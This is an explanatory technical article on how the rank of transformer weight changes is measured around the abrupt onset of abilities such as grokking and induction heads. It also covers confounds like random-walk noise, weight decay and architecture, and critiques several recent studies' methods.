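# Low-rank weight updates when transformers abruptly acquire an ability

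## What is a low-rank weight update, and what counts as an abrupt new ability?

A transformer is a neural network that makes predictions about a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or other symbols), usually predicting the next token. Nearly all large language models are transformers. Their behaviour depends on their weights, which are numbers arranged in matrices that training adjusts in many small steps. Much of the improvement is gradual, but some abilities appear within a short stretch of training after thousands of steps without visible progress. Several studies report that during that stretch, the weights of the attention layers change mainly along a few directions.

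The weight change between two points in training, written ΔW, is the later weight matrix minus the earlier one. It is a low-rank update when a few singular directions describe it almost completely. This definition requires some linear algebra and knowing which matrices in an attention layer are worth comparing.

### What an attention head computes

Each token in the sequence has a vector of numbers, and each layer of the network adds something to that vector. An attention head is the part of a layer that moves information from one token's vector to another's. It has four weight matrices: query (W_Q), key (W_K), value (W_V) and output (W_O). The head updates one token's vector xᵢ using the vectors xⱼ of the tokens that token can draw on, as follows.

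1. It computes a query W_Q xᵢ and, for every xⱼ, a key W_K xⱼ. The dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of their length, is the attention score of the pair.
2. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total. The result is a set of shares that sum to one, the attention pattern.
3. The head averages the value vectors W_V xⱼ in those proportions, multiplies the average by W_O and adds the result to xᵢ.

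The dot product in step 1 expands to xᵢᵀ(W_QᵀW_K)xⱼ, so the query and key matrices affect the score only through the query-key product W_QᵀW_K. Likewise, the value and output matrices affect the head's output only through W_O W_V. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, rewrote attention in this form and concluded that where a head attends is separable from what information it moves. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) therefore treats the two products as the canonical description of a head.

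The separate matrices, by contrast, can change without changing their product. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) proves that multiplying W_Q by any invertible matrix P and W_K by the inverse transpose of P leaves the query-key product unchanged. For example, doubling every query weight and halving every key weight changes both matrices a great deal but not what the head computes. The head's next training step may differ, however, because the query and key gradients scale in opposite directions, as *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out. The singular values of ΔW_Q therefore depend partly on an arbitrary choice of coordinates, unlike those of the change in the product.

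Many current models use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. The effective product therefore differs for every distance between two tokens, and W_QᵀW_K is only the product at distance zero. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026) finds that the only changes to W_Q and W_K that still leave attention scores the same are rotations and rescalings within pairs of dimensions.

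### Rank, singular directions and what one outer product can do

The matrix with rows (2, 4) and (3, 6) has rank one. Its second column is twice its first, so every output it can produce is a multiple of (2, 3), and the matrix is the outer product of the column (2, 3) and the row (1, 2). The rank of any matrix is the smallest number of outer products that add up to it. The singular value decomposition gives one such set of outer products, in which the input directions are perpendicular to each other, the output directions are too, and each pair of directions has a strength called its singular value.

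The matrix with rows (5, 4) and (4, 5) has rank two, with singular value 9 in the direction (1, 1) and 1 in the direction (1, −1). Keeping only the stronger part gives a matrix with 4.5 in every position, which misses each original entry by 0.5 and retains about 99% of the sum of squares. Real weight changes look like this matrix. Their rank is usually as high as it can be, because training noise affects every direction, so "low-rank" is a matter of degree that depends on how one summarises the singular values.

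A model's architecture also limits the rank of its weight updates. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, trained a small transformer with token vectors of 128 numbers and query vectors of 32. Each head's query-key product is a 128-by-128 matrix with rank at most 32, so its change between any two points in training has rank at most 64. If W_Q and W_K each change by a rank-one matrix, the product changes by a matrix of rank at most two.

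A low-rank update is different from a low-rank weight matrix. Adding one outer product to a full-rank matrix is a rank-one update, but the matrix generally stays at full rank. Lowering a matrix's rank by removing most of its weaker directions is a high-rank update.

A single outer product can make a head attend more from one kind of token to another. Suppose the direction *a* in the token vectors marks verbs and the direction *b* marks nouns, both of length one and perpendicular to each other and to every other feature. Adding α·abᵀ to the query-key product raises the score of a pair by α(a·xᵢ)(b·xⱼ), before the division in step 1. This increase is zero unless the receiving token i is a verb and token j is a noun, so tokens that are not verbs attend as before. If a verb can attend to ten tokens with equal scores, only one of them a noun, each gets 10% of its attention. Raising the noun's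 scaled score by 5 multiplies its weight by e⁵, or roughly 148, and leaves the other nine weights unchanged, so the noun's share rises to about 94%.

*Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) describes weight matrices as associative memories, sums of outer products in which each term raises the score of one chosen pair of input and output vectors. Random vectors with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular to each other, so one matrix can hold many pairs with little interference. The paper also proves that gradient descent produces sums of this form when the input and output vectors are fixed.

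### What happens in a training step

In one training step, the network makes predictions on a batch of examples, and a loss function measures how wrong they are. The gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose. The simplest update rule subtracts the gradient times a small learning rate from the weights. *The underlying structures of self-attention* (Saponati, Sager and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for the query-key product, this update is a weighted sum of outer products xᵢxⱼᵀ, one for each pair of a predicted token and a context token. The derivation treats the product as if training adjusted it directly, though in practice training adjusts W_Q and W_K. A batch usually contains far more pairs than the matrix has dimensions, so the sum is low-rank only if the heavily weighted pairs lie along a few shared directions.

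The grokking experiments described below use an optimiser called AdamW in place of the simple rule. Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, gives its update for a weight θ as

θ ← θ − η·m/(√v + ε) − ηλθ.

Here η is the learning rate, m is a running average of recent gradients (momentum), and v is a running average of their squares. Dividing by √v gives each weight its own step size, and the small constant ε prevents division by zero. The last term is weight decay, which shrinks each weight by a small fraction at every step.

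Each part of AdamW affects ΔW. Momentum makes successive updates resemble one another. The per-weight scaling can change the rank. On the first step, m/√v is just the sign of the gradient, so a gradient with rows (5, 4) and (4, 5), which has rank two, produces a scaled step of rank one. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformer, with η = 0.001 and λ = 1, weight decay shrank each weight by 0.1% per step. A weight with no gradient would lose about 63% of its size in 1,000 steps, so ΔW over a long stretch includes the shrinking of old weights as well as the growth of new ones. ε can also matter when √v is small. In a second network, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) without attention, Mehendale and Chopra found that √v was below ε for most weights late in training, and AdamW then behaved like plain gradient descent with momentum and a very large learning rate.

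Researchers rarely save the weights from every training step. They save checkpoints, and ΔW between two checkpoints is the sum of all the updates in between, so updates that cancel out don't show up in it.

### Three kinds of sudden change

Grokking is generalisation that arrives abruptly, long after a network has memorised its training data. The standard case is modular addition, where the network must learn, for example, that 60 + 50 is 13 modulo 97. Mehendale and Chopra trained their one-layer transformer on 30% of the 9,409 possible sums and tested it on the rest. Every run had memorised the training sums within 250 steps, but test accuracy reached 95% only between steps 6,500 and 21,000, depending on the random starting weights. One of the first 15 runs had still not reached 95% by step 25,000. Weight decay strongly affects the delay. In Verma's four-layer transformers, raising the weight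 decay coefficient λ from 0.1 to 2.0 cut the time to grok from 1,090 passes through the training data to 83.

Abrupt learning is a sudden drop in the *training* loss after a plateau during which the network has memorised nothing. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explicitly distinguishes this from grokking. In one of the paper's tasks, a one-layer transformer receives 16 random bits and must output 16 more, each the parity (odd or even sum) of three particular input bits. The loss falls in jumps. In one jump the paper examines, between steps 2,500 and 3,000, two heads went from attending nearly uniformly to focusing on the bits that determine a single output.

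Abrupt learning is less tidy in pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict general text, because one skill appears suddenly among thousands that the same loss averages over. The historical example is the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated patterns. Given A B … A, it raises the probability of B. This takes two layers. A head in the first layer copies information about the preceding token into each token's vector, and the induction head in the second layer then finds the position whose preceding token matches the current one. After "The Dursleys" has occurred a few times, a model with an induction head assigns a higher probability to "leys" after "Durs".

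*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) tracked these heads through the training of 34 transformers. It measured in-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text, as the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th. This difference was under 0.15 nats (units of natural logarithm) before a window at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens, and about 0.4 nats after it. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve showed a bump. One-layer models did not form induction heads or show the sudden improvement in in-context learning.

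The mechanism of an induction head does not guarantee that its weight update is low-rank. Bietti and colleagues built an induction head out of outer products for text with 65 distinct characters, and a head that matches every character with its own earlier copy needs up to 65 outer products. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found that three dimensions account for the emergence of an induction head in a simplified two-layer transformer. The two results are compatible because Muşat and colleagues count dimensions of parameter space, which has one axis for every weight in the network. A single direction in that space can strengthen all 65 pairs together, and so change a matrix by rank 65. In this literature, "a few directions" can therefore mean either a few dimensions of parameter space or a low-rank change to a matrix,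 and a result about one does not carry over to the other.

### Where the onset falls

The onset of an ability is the training step at which a stated measure of it first crosses a stated threshold, so changing either can change the onset. In Mehendale and Chopra's MLP, average test accuracy was below 5% at step 8,000, 37% at step 10,000 and 95% at about step 12,600. A threshold of 30% would put the onset more than 2,000 steps earlier than the 95% they use. Verma uses 99%. These differences matter when judging whether a change in the weights came before or after the ability.

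Checkpoint spacing also makes the timing of a new skill uncertain. For the Pythia models, a public family of language models with saved checkpoints, Baherwani and colleagues find the first checkpoint at which the correct next token is the model's most probable one, then date the skill to the midpoint between that checkpoint and the previous one. After step 1,000, the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the estimate can be off by up to 500 steps either way. They date the skill separately for each test sentence because examples of the same task are learned at different steps, and averaging many of them would make the change look smoother than it is in any one.

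The apparent suddenness could come from the measure itself. Testing whether the correct token is the most probable one gives an all-or-nothing result, so a slow rise in probability would register as a jump. Schaeffer and co-workers raised this objection in 2023 against abrupt abilities in general. Baherwani and colleagues plotted the probability of the correct token, a continuous quantity, and found that it also jumps from one checkpoint to the next. This answers the objection only at a resolution of 1,000 steps, because a smooth climb lasting 800 steps would look the same. Olsson and colleagues had only 15 points in time for their large models, and they caution that two events in the same window are weaker evidence of a link between them there.

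### Three separate questions

When a model's attention weights change by a nearly rank-one matrix around the onset of an ability, there are three separate questions to answer. The first is whether the change is low-rank by a measure that would have given a different result had the model learned nothing. Answering this requires comparison runs and attention to the optimiser. The second is whether the change carries the ability, which can be tested by adding only its leading directions to the earlier checkpoint or removing them from the later one. The third is whether the change causes the onset, which can be tested by intervening beforehand and seeing whether the ability arrives sooner, later or never.

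It takes separate evidence to show that a weight change is concentrated in a few directions, that the ability depends on it, and that it determines when the ability appears. Weight decay can produce a concentrated change that contributes nothing to the ability, and an ability can depend on directions with small singular values. The ability may also depend on a change while something else determines when it appears. Baherwani and colleagues made a skill appear in earlier Pythia checkpoints by patching in attention patterns from later ones, but that result doesn't establish the rank of the weight change that produced those patterns.

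## How is the rank of a weight change measured?

Papers in this area call four different things low-rank: a weight matrix, the change in a weight matrix, the path of the weights through parameter space, and a run of consecutive updates. Yongzhong Xu, who made most of the direct measurements on attention weights, has used all four. Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, compares the weight matrix, the path and the run of updates, and calls them "fundamentally different matrices with different spectra". (The spectrum of a matrix is its list of singular values.)

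### The four objects

Computing the singular values of the weight matrix W requires one checkpoint. These singular values describe the whole matrix at that point in training, including whatever remains of its random initialization.

The weight change ΔW is the weights at a later training step t minus the weights at an earlier step s. If s is just before the onset of the ability and t is just after it, ΔW includes only what changed while the ability appeared. If s is the start of training, ΔW also includes all earlier changes. For an attention head, the change in the query-key product is the later product minus the earlier one. This differs from the product of ΔW_Q and ΔW_K, which omits the terms that combine the change in one matrix with the earlier weights of the other. Xu's studies analyse W_Q and W_K separately, so their figures depend partly on the choice of coordinates.

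The path treats each snapshot of the weights as a single point. In Xu's grokking experiments, the procedure is as follows.

1. Save the matrix every 100 steps.
2. Subtract the initial matrix from each snapshot and flatten the result into one long row. A 128-by-128 matrix becomes a row of 16,384 numbers.
3. Stack the rows into a matrix X, and subtract from each column its mean.
4. Compute the singular values σ₁, σ₂, … of X.

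The first-component share is σ₁² divided by the sum of all the σᵢ². It is the fraction of the variance along the best-fitting direction, and it is 100% if the snapshots lie on a straight line.

Some papers leave out the centring in step 3, which can change the answer completely. Suppose the weights move 10 units in one direction and then wobble by 1 unit in another, giving three snapshots at (10, 1), (10, 0) and (10, −1). Without centring, the first component is the displacement that all three share, and it accounts for 99% of the sum of squares. Centring removes that displacement and leaves only the wobble.

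The update window covers a short stretch of training instead of the whole run. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories*, uses "update" to mean the difference between neighbouring checkpoints, δᵢ = θᵢ₊₁ − θᵢ, not a single optimiser step. Here θ is the vector of all p weights in the model. Xu stacks m consecutive updates as the rows of an m-by-p matrix, whose singular values are the update-window spectrum. In a 51-million-parameter language model, Xu saved checkpoints every 200 steps, so a window of 10 updates covered 2,000 steps.

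Because the matrices are flattened, a direction of the path or the window is a direction in parameter space. The matrix change it represents can have any rank, as with the induction head's 65 character pairs.

### Cases where they disagree

Suppose a 128-by-128 weight matrix changes by t times the identity matrix, with t growing steadily. Every flattened snapshot of this change, ΔW, is a multiple of the same vector, so the path is one-dimensional and its first-component share is 100%. But ΔW has 128 equal singular values, so it is as far from low-rank as a matrix of its size can be.

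Suppose that every step adds a rank-one matrix of the same norm, with input and output directions perpendicular to all the earlier ones. After 50 steps, ΔW has rank 50 and the path spans 50 dimensions. A window of ten updates has ten equal singular values. A long path still has about 61% of its variance along one direction, as a random walk does, so the first-component share is misleading here.

In *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, Xu (2026) reports that the rank of the training path and the rank of the individual weight changes disagree. Xu trained transformers with two or four layers on three arithmetic tasks at once, in 15 combinations of model size and weight decay. Xu then computed the leading directions of each model's training path without centring, projected the final weights onto them and tested the resulting model. Two to six directions were enough to keep 95% of the final accuracy.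 But the average ΔW needed about half of its singular directions to reach 90% of its sum of squares, and 77–80% to reach 99%. When Xu cut every ΔW in the transformer layers to rank 64, mean accuracy fell to between 3% and 87%, depending on the model and the weight decay. Xu concludes that training moves along a few directions in parameter space, while the learned algorithm is spread across full-rank changes in many matrices.

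Neither half of that conclusion is well supported. The final model is a single point, so it can always be rebuilt exactly from one direction, the straight line from the initial weights to the final ones. Two to six directions fitted to the whole path also work, but this shows only that those directions come close to that line.

The high rank of ΔW may come from the starting weights. Xu measures ΔW from initialisation, and weight decay had almost entirely erased the random starting matrix by the end of training. In the smallest model at the weakest weight decay, training took about 157,000 steps, enough to shrink an unused weight by a factor of several million. ΔW therefore contains the starting matrix with its sign reversed. In a large square matrix of independent random numbers, it takes 51% of the singular directions to capture 90% of the sum of squared entries and 77% to capture 99%, which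 is very close to what Xu measured. Cutting ΔW to rank 64 and adding it back to the starting weights would leave part of the random start uncancelled, which alone could ruin the model's accuracy. Truncating the final W instead would avoid this problem.

### From a list of singular values to one number

Measuring rank also requires a statistic that reduces the chosen matrix's spectrum to a single number. The table applies five such statistics to two spectra. The first has singular values 6, 2, 1 and 1. The second has one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 1, which is roughly what one strong direction plus training noise looks like.

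| Statistic | Formula | 6, 2, 1, 1 | One 10, a hundred 1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | Σσᵢ² / σ₁² | 1.17 | 2 |
| Effective rank | exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), with pᵢ = σᵢ / Σσⱼ | 2.97 | 89 |
| First-component share | σ₁² / Σσᵢ² | 86% | 50% |
| 99% count | fewest directions with 99% of Σσᵢ² | 4 | 99 |
| Position of the largest ratio | the k with the largest σₖ / σₖ₊₁ | 1 | 1 |

For singular values of 6, 2, 1 and 1, the squares are 36, 4, 1 and 1, which sum to 42. The stable rank is 42/36, or 1.17, and the first-component share is 36/42, or 86%. The name "first-component share" strictly applies only when the matrix is a centred series of snapshots, but the arithmetic is the same for any matrix. As shares of the sum, the running totals of the squares are 86%, 95%, 98% and 100%, so the 99% count is four and a 95% count would be two.

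The effective rank uses the singular values themselves, not their squares. Dividing the singular values 6, 2, 1 and 1 by their sum, 10, gives shares of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The entropy of these shares is 1.09, and the effective rank is the exponential of this entropy, 2.97. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon* (2026) notes that the effective rank always lies between 1 and the true rank, and equals the true rank when all the nonzero singular values are equal.

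The choice of statistic matters a lot for the second spectrum, which has a stable rank of 2 and an effective rank of 89. Stable rank squares the singular values, which gives the strongest direction much more weight, so a long tail of weak directions barely changes it. Effective rank mostly measures that tail. Calling an update "low rank" therefore means little without naming the statistic. The size of the matrix matters too, since an effective rank of 30 is low for a matrix with 512 directions but almost the maximum for one with 32.

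Papers use "effective rank" for different quantities. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) uses it for the entropy without the exponential, which would be 1.09 for the first spectrum (6, 2, 1 and 1). *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon* applies the standard formula to weights and gradients, but for the network's internal features it applies the formula to a covariance matrix, whose singular values are proportional to the squares of the features' singular values. Squaring the values in the first spectrum would lower its effective rank from 2.97 to 1.71. *Low-Dimensional Execution Manifolds in Transformer Learning Dynamics* (Xu, 2026) uses the term for the number of path components that hold 90% of the variance, which would be 2.

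Unlike the other four measures, the largest ratio is based on a gap between neighbouring values. For 6, 2, 1 and 1, the ratios between neighbours are 3, 2 and 1, so the largest gap comes after the first value. Xu applies this rule to the update window and calls the position of the gap the signal rank, treating the directions before the gap as consistent movement and those after it as noise.

The rule gives a signal rank even for pure noise, because every spectrum has a largest ratio, so the size of that ratio matters as well as its position. The rule is also sensitive to the smallest singular values. If the spectrum were 6, 2, 1 and 0.2, the largest ratio would be the last one, 5, and the signal rank would rise from one to three. In the grokking experiments, Xu multiplies each ratio by σₖ's share of the sum of the singular values, which returns the signal rank to one in this example.

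The measured rank also depends on the criterion used to choose the gap between singular values. *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories* gives a signal rank of three for GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. Placing the gap at the largest ratio between consecutive singular values gave one or two, depending on the stage of training. A test based on random-matrix theory, which counts the singular values larger than unstructured noise would produce, gave seven. Xu chose the ratio between the third and fourth singular values because it had the strongest correlation (0.87) with the loss on held-out text. That ratio may still be a useful signal, but it averaged about 1.08, where 1 would mean no gap, so it is weak evidence that exactly three directions matter.

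### Counting directions by what the network still does

All five statistics are based on the assumption that a direction matters in proportion to its singular value. In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026), also by Xu, the first path direction typically accounted for 70–90% of the variance, but a model rebuilt from that direction alone performed near chance.

The alternative is to remove directions and see what breaks. Mehendale and Chopra keep the k strongest singular directions of one weight matrix, leave the rest of the network unchanged and run it on the test inputs. They report two counts:

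- The accuracy count is the smallest k that preserves 99% of the original test accuracy.
- The output count is the smallest k for which ‖fₖ − f‖ ≤ 0.1 ‖f‖. Here f is the list of all the network's outputs on the test inputs, fₖ is the same list after truncation, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squares.

For networks trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, the average of each input's outputs is first subtracted from those outputs. The softmax function ignores a constant added to every output, so such a shift should not count as a change.

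The accuracy count can fall even if the network keeps using the same directions, because accuracy depends only on which output is largest. Suppose the right answer has an output of 0.6 and the best wrong answer has 0.5. Removing a certain direction lowers the right output by 0.1 and raises the wrong one by 0.1, so the prediction flips and the direction counts as necessary. Later in training, the right output is still 0.6 but the wrong one has dropped to 0.1. Removing the direction shifts both outputs by the same amounts as before, but the right answer still wins, 0.5 to 0.2, so the direction no longer counts as necessary.

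This happened in Mehendale and Chopra's MLP between steps 12,500 and 20,000. Its median margin grew from about 0.1 to 0.47, and the accuracy count of its first layer fell from 110 to 65 of 128 directions. Judged by accuracy alone, the solution seemed to have become much more compact. But the output count was about 122 both before the onset and at step 20,000. An untrained MLP needed 116 directions by this measure and one trained on random labels needed 123, so a high output count alone does not show whether the network has generalised.

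The output count depends on its tolerance. The MLP's training target is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the other 96, which contains all possible frequencies equally. Mehendale and Chopra calculate that a network matching this target would change its outputs by about 14% if it lost a single frequency, which exceeds the 10% limit. An MLP trained with cross-entropy needed 81 directions at the end of training with a tolerance of 10%, and 100 with 5%. They also counted the directions needed to keep the margins, rather than the outputs, within 10%. In the original MLP, that count went from 124 to 113 and back to 121, a much smaller dip than in the accuracy count.

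The rank needed to keep most of a matrix's sum of squares can be higher or lower than the rank needed to preserve the model's accuracy. In Mehendale and Chopra's trained transformers, the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors, needed about 9 directions to keep 95% of its sum of squares and 30 to keep 99%, but only 8 to preserve accuracy. In Xu's experiment with three tasks, rank-50 versions of ΔW kept about 88% of the sum of squares, but accuracy was at chance. The two experiments are not directly comparable, because Mehendale and Chopra truncated W one matrix at a time, while Xu truncated ΔW in all the transformer layers at once, where errors can compound.

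Truncation also needs a control, because a network that works with its top 13 directions might work equally well with any 13. Mehendale and Chopra therefore compared the strongest directions of one MLP matrix in their transformer with random subspaces of the same size. The top 13 or so directions gave 99.8% test accuracy, and the random subspaces gave 12.5%. But the method finds only structure that lines up with singular directions, which are always perpendicular to one another. A network that stores features along overlapping directions could seem to need more or fewer directions than it has features.

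### What each measure needs

The spectrum of W or ΔW takes the least compute, because it requires one or two checkpoints and one decomposition per matrix. Function-based counts also need only one checkpoint, but the network has to run on the test inputs again for every k. This is easy with 9,409 possible sums but takes a lot of compute with a large language model and a varied test set.

The path and the window require many checkpoints. They also require the singular values of X, a matrix with m rows and a column for every weight. These can be found without decomposing X, because they are the square roots of the eigenvalues of XXᵀ, the m-by-m matrix of dot products between the rows. For a window of ten updates to a model with 124 million weights, XXᵀ is 10 by 10.

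Storage is harder to avoid, because each checkpoint of a 124-million-parameter model takes about half a gigabyte at four bytes per weight. Xu proposes storing only 100 random combinations of the weights for a window of ten. The resulting ratios were off by an average of 5.7% in GPT-2 and 7.4% in the 51-million-parameter model, where the worst error was 20%. This is too inaccurate for GPT-2, because a 5.7% error in a ratio of 1.08 is about 0.06, which is most of the ratio's distance from 1.

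The window length can reverse conclusions about timing. In the 51-million-parameter model, the ratio between the second and third singular values lagged changes in validation loss by one checkpoint with 10 updates per window, but led them by one checkpoint with 20. A claim that the spectrum changes before the model's performance should therefore hold for several window lengths.

The choice of step matters just as much for single-checkpoint measures. The accuracy count in Mehendale and Chopra's MLP rose again from 65 at step 20,000 to 89 at step 100,000, while test accuracy stayed at 100%, and they recommend reporting the training step with every count. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026) gives a starker example from MLPs trained on modular arithmetic with different limits on weight size. At the onset, the embedding matrices of two of these MLPs had effective ranks of about 46 and 48.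 After much longer training, the first, which never fully generalised, was still at about 42, while the second had fallen to about 12. Across the MLPs that did generalise, the effective rank at the onset was three to five times its final value, and in a transformer it was typically 1.3 to 1.5 times the final value. In some of the MLPs, the effective rank levelled off after the onset and then fell again much later, so even a value that has levelled off may not be final.

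## What can make an update look low-rank when nothing has been learned?

A network's weights can move mostly along one direction because of noise, weight decay or the way the network is built. These effects are often large, and simple calculations give their expected size.

### Random walks

Suppose that training did nothing but add a random step to the weights between one snapshot and the next. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, calculated how the variance of such a path divides among its components. (PCA, or principal component analysis, is the procedure that produces the first-component share.)

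In a space with many more dimensions than the walk has steps, random steps are almost perpendicular to one another. The dot product of two snapshots then depends only on how many steps they share, and these dot products determine the singular values of the snapshot matrix X. After centring, the squared singular values are proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. Since the series 1/k² sums to π²/6, component k's share of the variance is 6/(π²k²). The first component explains 61% of the variance, the second explains 15%, and the first twelve together explain 95%. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the formula closely.

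The share is so high because a walk in that many dimensions almost never doubles back. Its early and late snapshots end up far apart, and the first component roughly follows the line between them. The path also traces a smooth half cosine wave along the first component, so a smooth curve isn't evidence of learning either.

The formula should apply to Xu's grokking experiments on modular arithmetic, which provide about 30 snapshots of 16,384 weights by the onset. Xu found that the first component's share was 68–83% for the attention matrices, so the lowest share is only 7 points above that of a random walk. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) repeated the analysis on two other tasks. SCAN involves turning commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, and Dyck involves giving the nesting depth at each point in a string of parentheses. On these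 tasks, the attention matrices had shares of 70–85%, but the MLP matrices had shares of only 40–60%, which is lower than a random walk would produce.

Xu compared the shares with those of simulated paths that had the same step lengths but random directions, and the attention matrices' shares were much higher. This rules out a walk with no preferred direction, but it doesn't show that the preferred direction is related to the new ability, because even a small steady drift can greatly raise the first component's share. If the drift in each interval is a quarter as long as the random step, that share is about 90% after 100 snapshots. Similarly, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that the path of ResNet-50-v2, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters, resembled a random walk except for an unusually large first component.

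The first-component share expected from noise also depends on centring. For a random walk, it is 61% with centring and 8/π², or 81%, without. *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training* (2026) argues against centring on the grounds that it removes the main drift. Centring does remove a displacement that was complete before the first snapshot, but a steady drift in a straight line has a first-component share of 100% with or without it.

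Component counts also need to be compared with those of a random walk, which can be low too. In experiments on compressing text into token vectors, *Progressive Cramming* (2026) reports that about 13 components held 99% of a path's variance in models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. This was 82–89% of the count for a random walk with matching step sizes. With the larger Llama-3.1-8B, the path needed about 83 components, while the random walk needed 51.

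Update windows avoid this problem, because independent random updates of equal length have nearly equal singular values. But a short window makes the signal rank uninformative. Xu used only three updates per window for Dyck and five for SCAN. With three, the signal rank can only be one or two. When the singular values are nearly equal, Xu's weighted rule gives one unless the second gap is more than about twice the first. Xu found a signal rank of one in every grokking run, but with three updates noise would usually give the same result. The ratios, about 2 to 6, are better evidence that one direction stood out.

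### Weight decay

Weight decay can produce a perfectly one-dimensional path by itself. This is an inference from AdamW's update rule, not an experimental result. With a learning rate of 0.001 and weight decay of 1.0, the settings in Xu's modular arithmetic runs and in Mehendale and Chopra's transformer, each step multiplies the weights by 0.999. If the gradient were always zero, the weights after t steps would be

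W_t = 0.999ᵗ W₀, so ΔW = −(1 − 0.999ᵗ) W₀.

The weights would shrink to about 5% of their initial values after 3,000 steps and 2% after 4,000. The path is therefore a straight line with a first-component share of 100%, while ΔW has full rank, like W₀. A 128-by-128 matrix of independent random numbers would have an effective rank of about 103 and a stable rank of about 32.

Real training adds gradient steps to this decay, but the decay can still dominate. In one of Xu's Dyck runs, the largest singular value of a query matrix went from 1.39 to 1.24 over 20,000 steps, while the second fell from 1.36 to less than 0.001. The squared entries of a random matrix of this size with a largest singular value of 1.39 sum to about 62, while those of the final matrix sum to about 1.5. By this estimate, roughly 98% of the sum of squares of ΔW comes from erasing the random initial weights, and only about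 2% from the direction that survived.

A random-walk null does not control for weight decay. It keeps the length of each step but randomises the direction, while decay moves the starting weights in the same direction at every step. A network that learned nothing would therefore be far above the null.

A run without weight decay doesn't control for the shrinking either, because removing decay usually removes the grokking too. On SCAN and Dyck, Xu reports shares of 70–90% with decay and 15–30% without it. That difference could come from the new ability or from decay erasing the initial weights. Its size is also uncertain, since Xu's modular arithmetic paper describes the shares without decay as "moderately high".

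Xu's modular arithmetic experiments include a better comparison: two operations that never grokked even with a weight decay of 1.0. But the paper is inconsistent about them. Its abstract gives the 68–83% range for all 36 conditions, including these two operations, while its results section gives it only for the runs that grokked. If the abstract is right, the concentration is not specific to grokking.

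Decay has the opposite effect on noise. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also analysed a random walk with a pull of 0.001 per step towards the origin. A walk that starts near the origin behaves like an ordinary random walk for about 500 steps, then wanders at a roughly constant distance from the origin. Its variance spreads over more components from then on, so 61% is too high a baseline for noise in a long run with weight decay. A walk that starts far from the origin first moves inwards, much as random initial weights do under decay.

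Multiplying a weight matrix by 0.999 leaves its effective rank unchanged, but the effective rank falls when the random weights shrink while the gradient maintains a few other directions, whatever those directions are for. This lowered the effective rank of the MLP's input weights in Mehendale and Chopra's transformer to about 60% of its initial value before grokking, so they measured compression only from step 4,000 onwards to exclude the early fall. They also tested whether the concentration of the singular values could give early warning of grokking. With a baseline of 2,500 or 5,000 steps, this measure gave a warning before the onset in all 14 runs that grokked, but also in all seven that never did.

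Weight decay can dominate the updates after the onset. Once the gradients are small, each update is mostly a small negative multiple of the current weights, and a window of such updates has one large singular value. *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026) reports that the leading update direction switches from gradient-driven to decay-driven at grokking, and that decay maintains the gap between singular values afterwards. So a gap that keeps widening after the onset is not a sign of further learning.

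Other optimiser settings can change the rank. Mehendale and Chopra continued training their MLP from step 20,000, when its test accuracy was already 100%, and varied only AdamW's ε. By step 100,000, the effective rank of the first layer was 118 with ε = 10⁻⁶ and 95 with ε = 10⁻⁹. Test accuracy stayed at 100% in both cases. Weight decay limited the fall in rank here by restraining the growth of the strongest directions. At the usual ε of 10⁻⁸, the effective rank fell to 105 with weight decay and to 98 without it.

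### Architecture, head size and batch

The input to Mehendale and Chopra's one-layer transformer is always two numbers and an equals sign. The network makes its prediction at the equals sign, so only the attention pattern at that position affects the output. The vector there, x₌, is the same for every sum, so each head has just one query vector, q = W_Q x₌.

This limits the gradients to rank one. The gradient of W_Q is a sum over training examples of outer products g x₌ᵀ, where g is the gradient with respect to the query. Every term has the same x₌, so the sum is a single outer product. In the gradient of W_K, every term has the same q on the left, so that gradient has rank one too. AdamW largely preserves this rank-one form. If each entry of the gradient is a row factor times a column factor, dividing each entry by its own typical size leaves a matrix of the same form, provided x₌ changes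 slowly and ε is negligible.

Weight decay then erases the random initial weights and leaves about one direction per head. With the four heads stacked together, four singular directions held 99% of the sum of squares of the query weights in all 14 of the grokked transformers that Mehendale and Chopra analysed, and also in all seven that memorised without grokking. The key weights also needed four directions to reach 99%, except in three runs with a weight decay of 0.1, which ended with about 8% of the random initial weights remaining and needed 18 or 19. Someone who examined only the grokked networks could easily have mistaken the low rank of their query weights for a sign of grokking. The MLP's input weights did differ, needing about 18 directions in the networks that grokked and 68–84 in those that did not.

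This particular limit does not apply to Xu's modular arithmetic transformer. It predicts at the position of the first number, so its queries vary from one sum to another.

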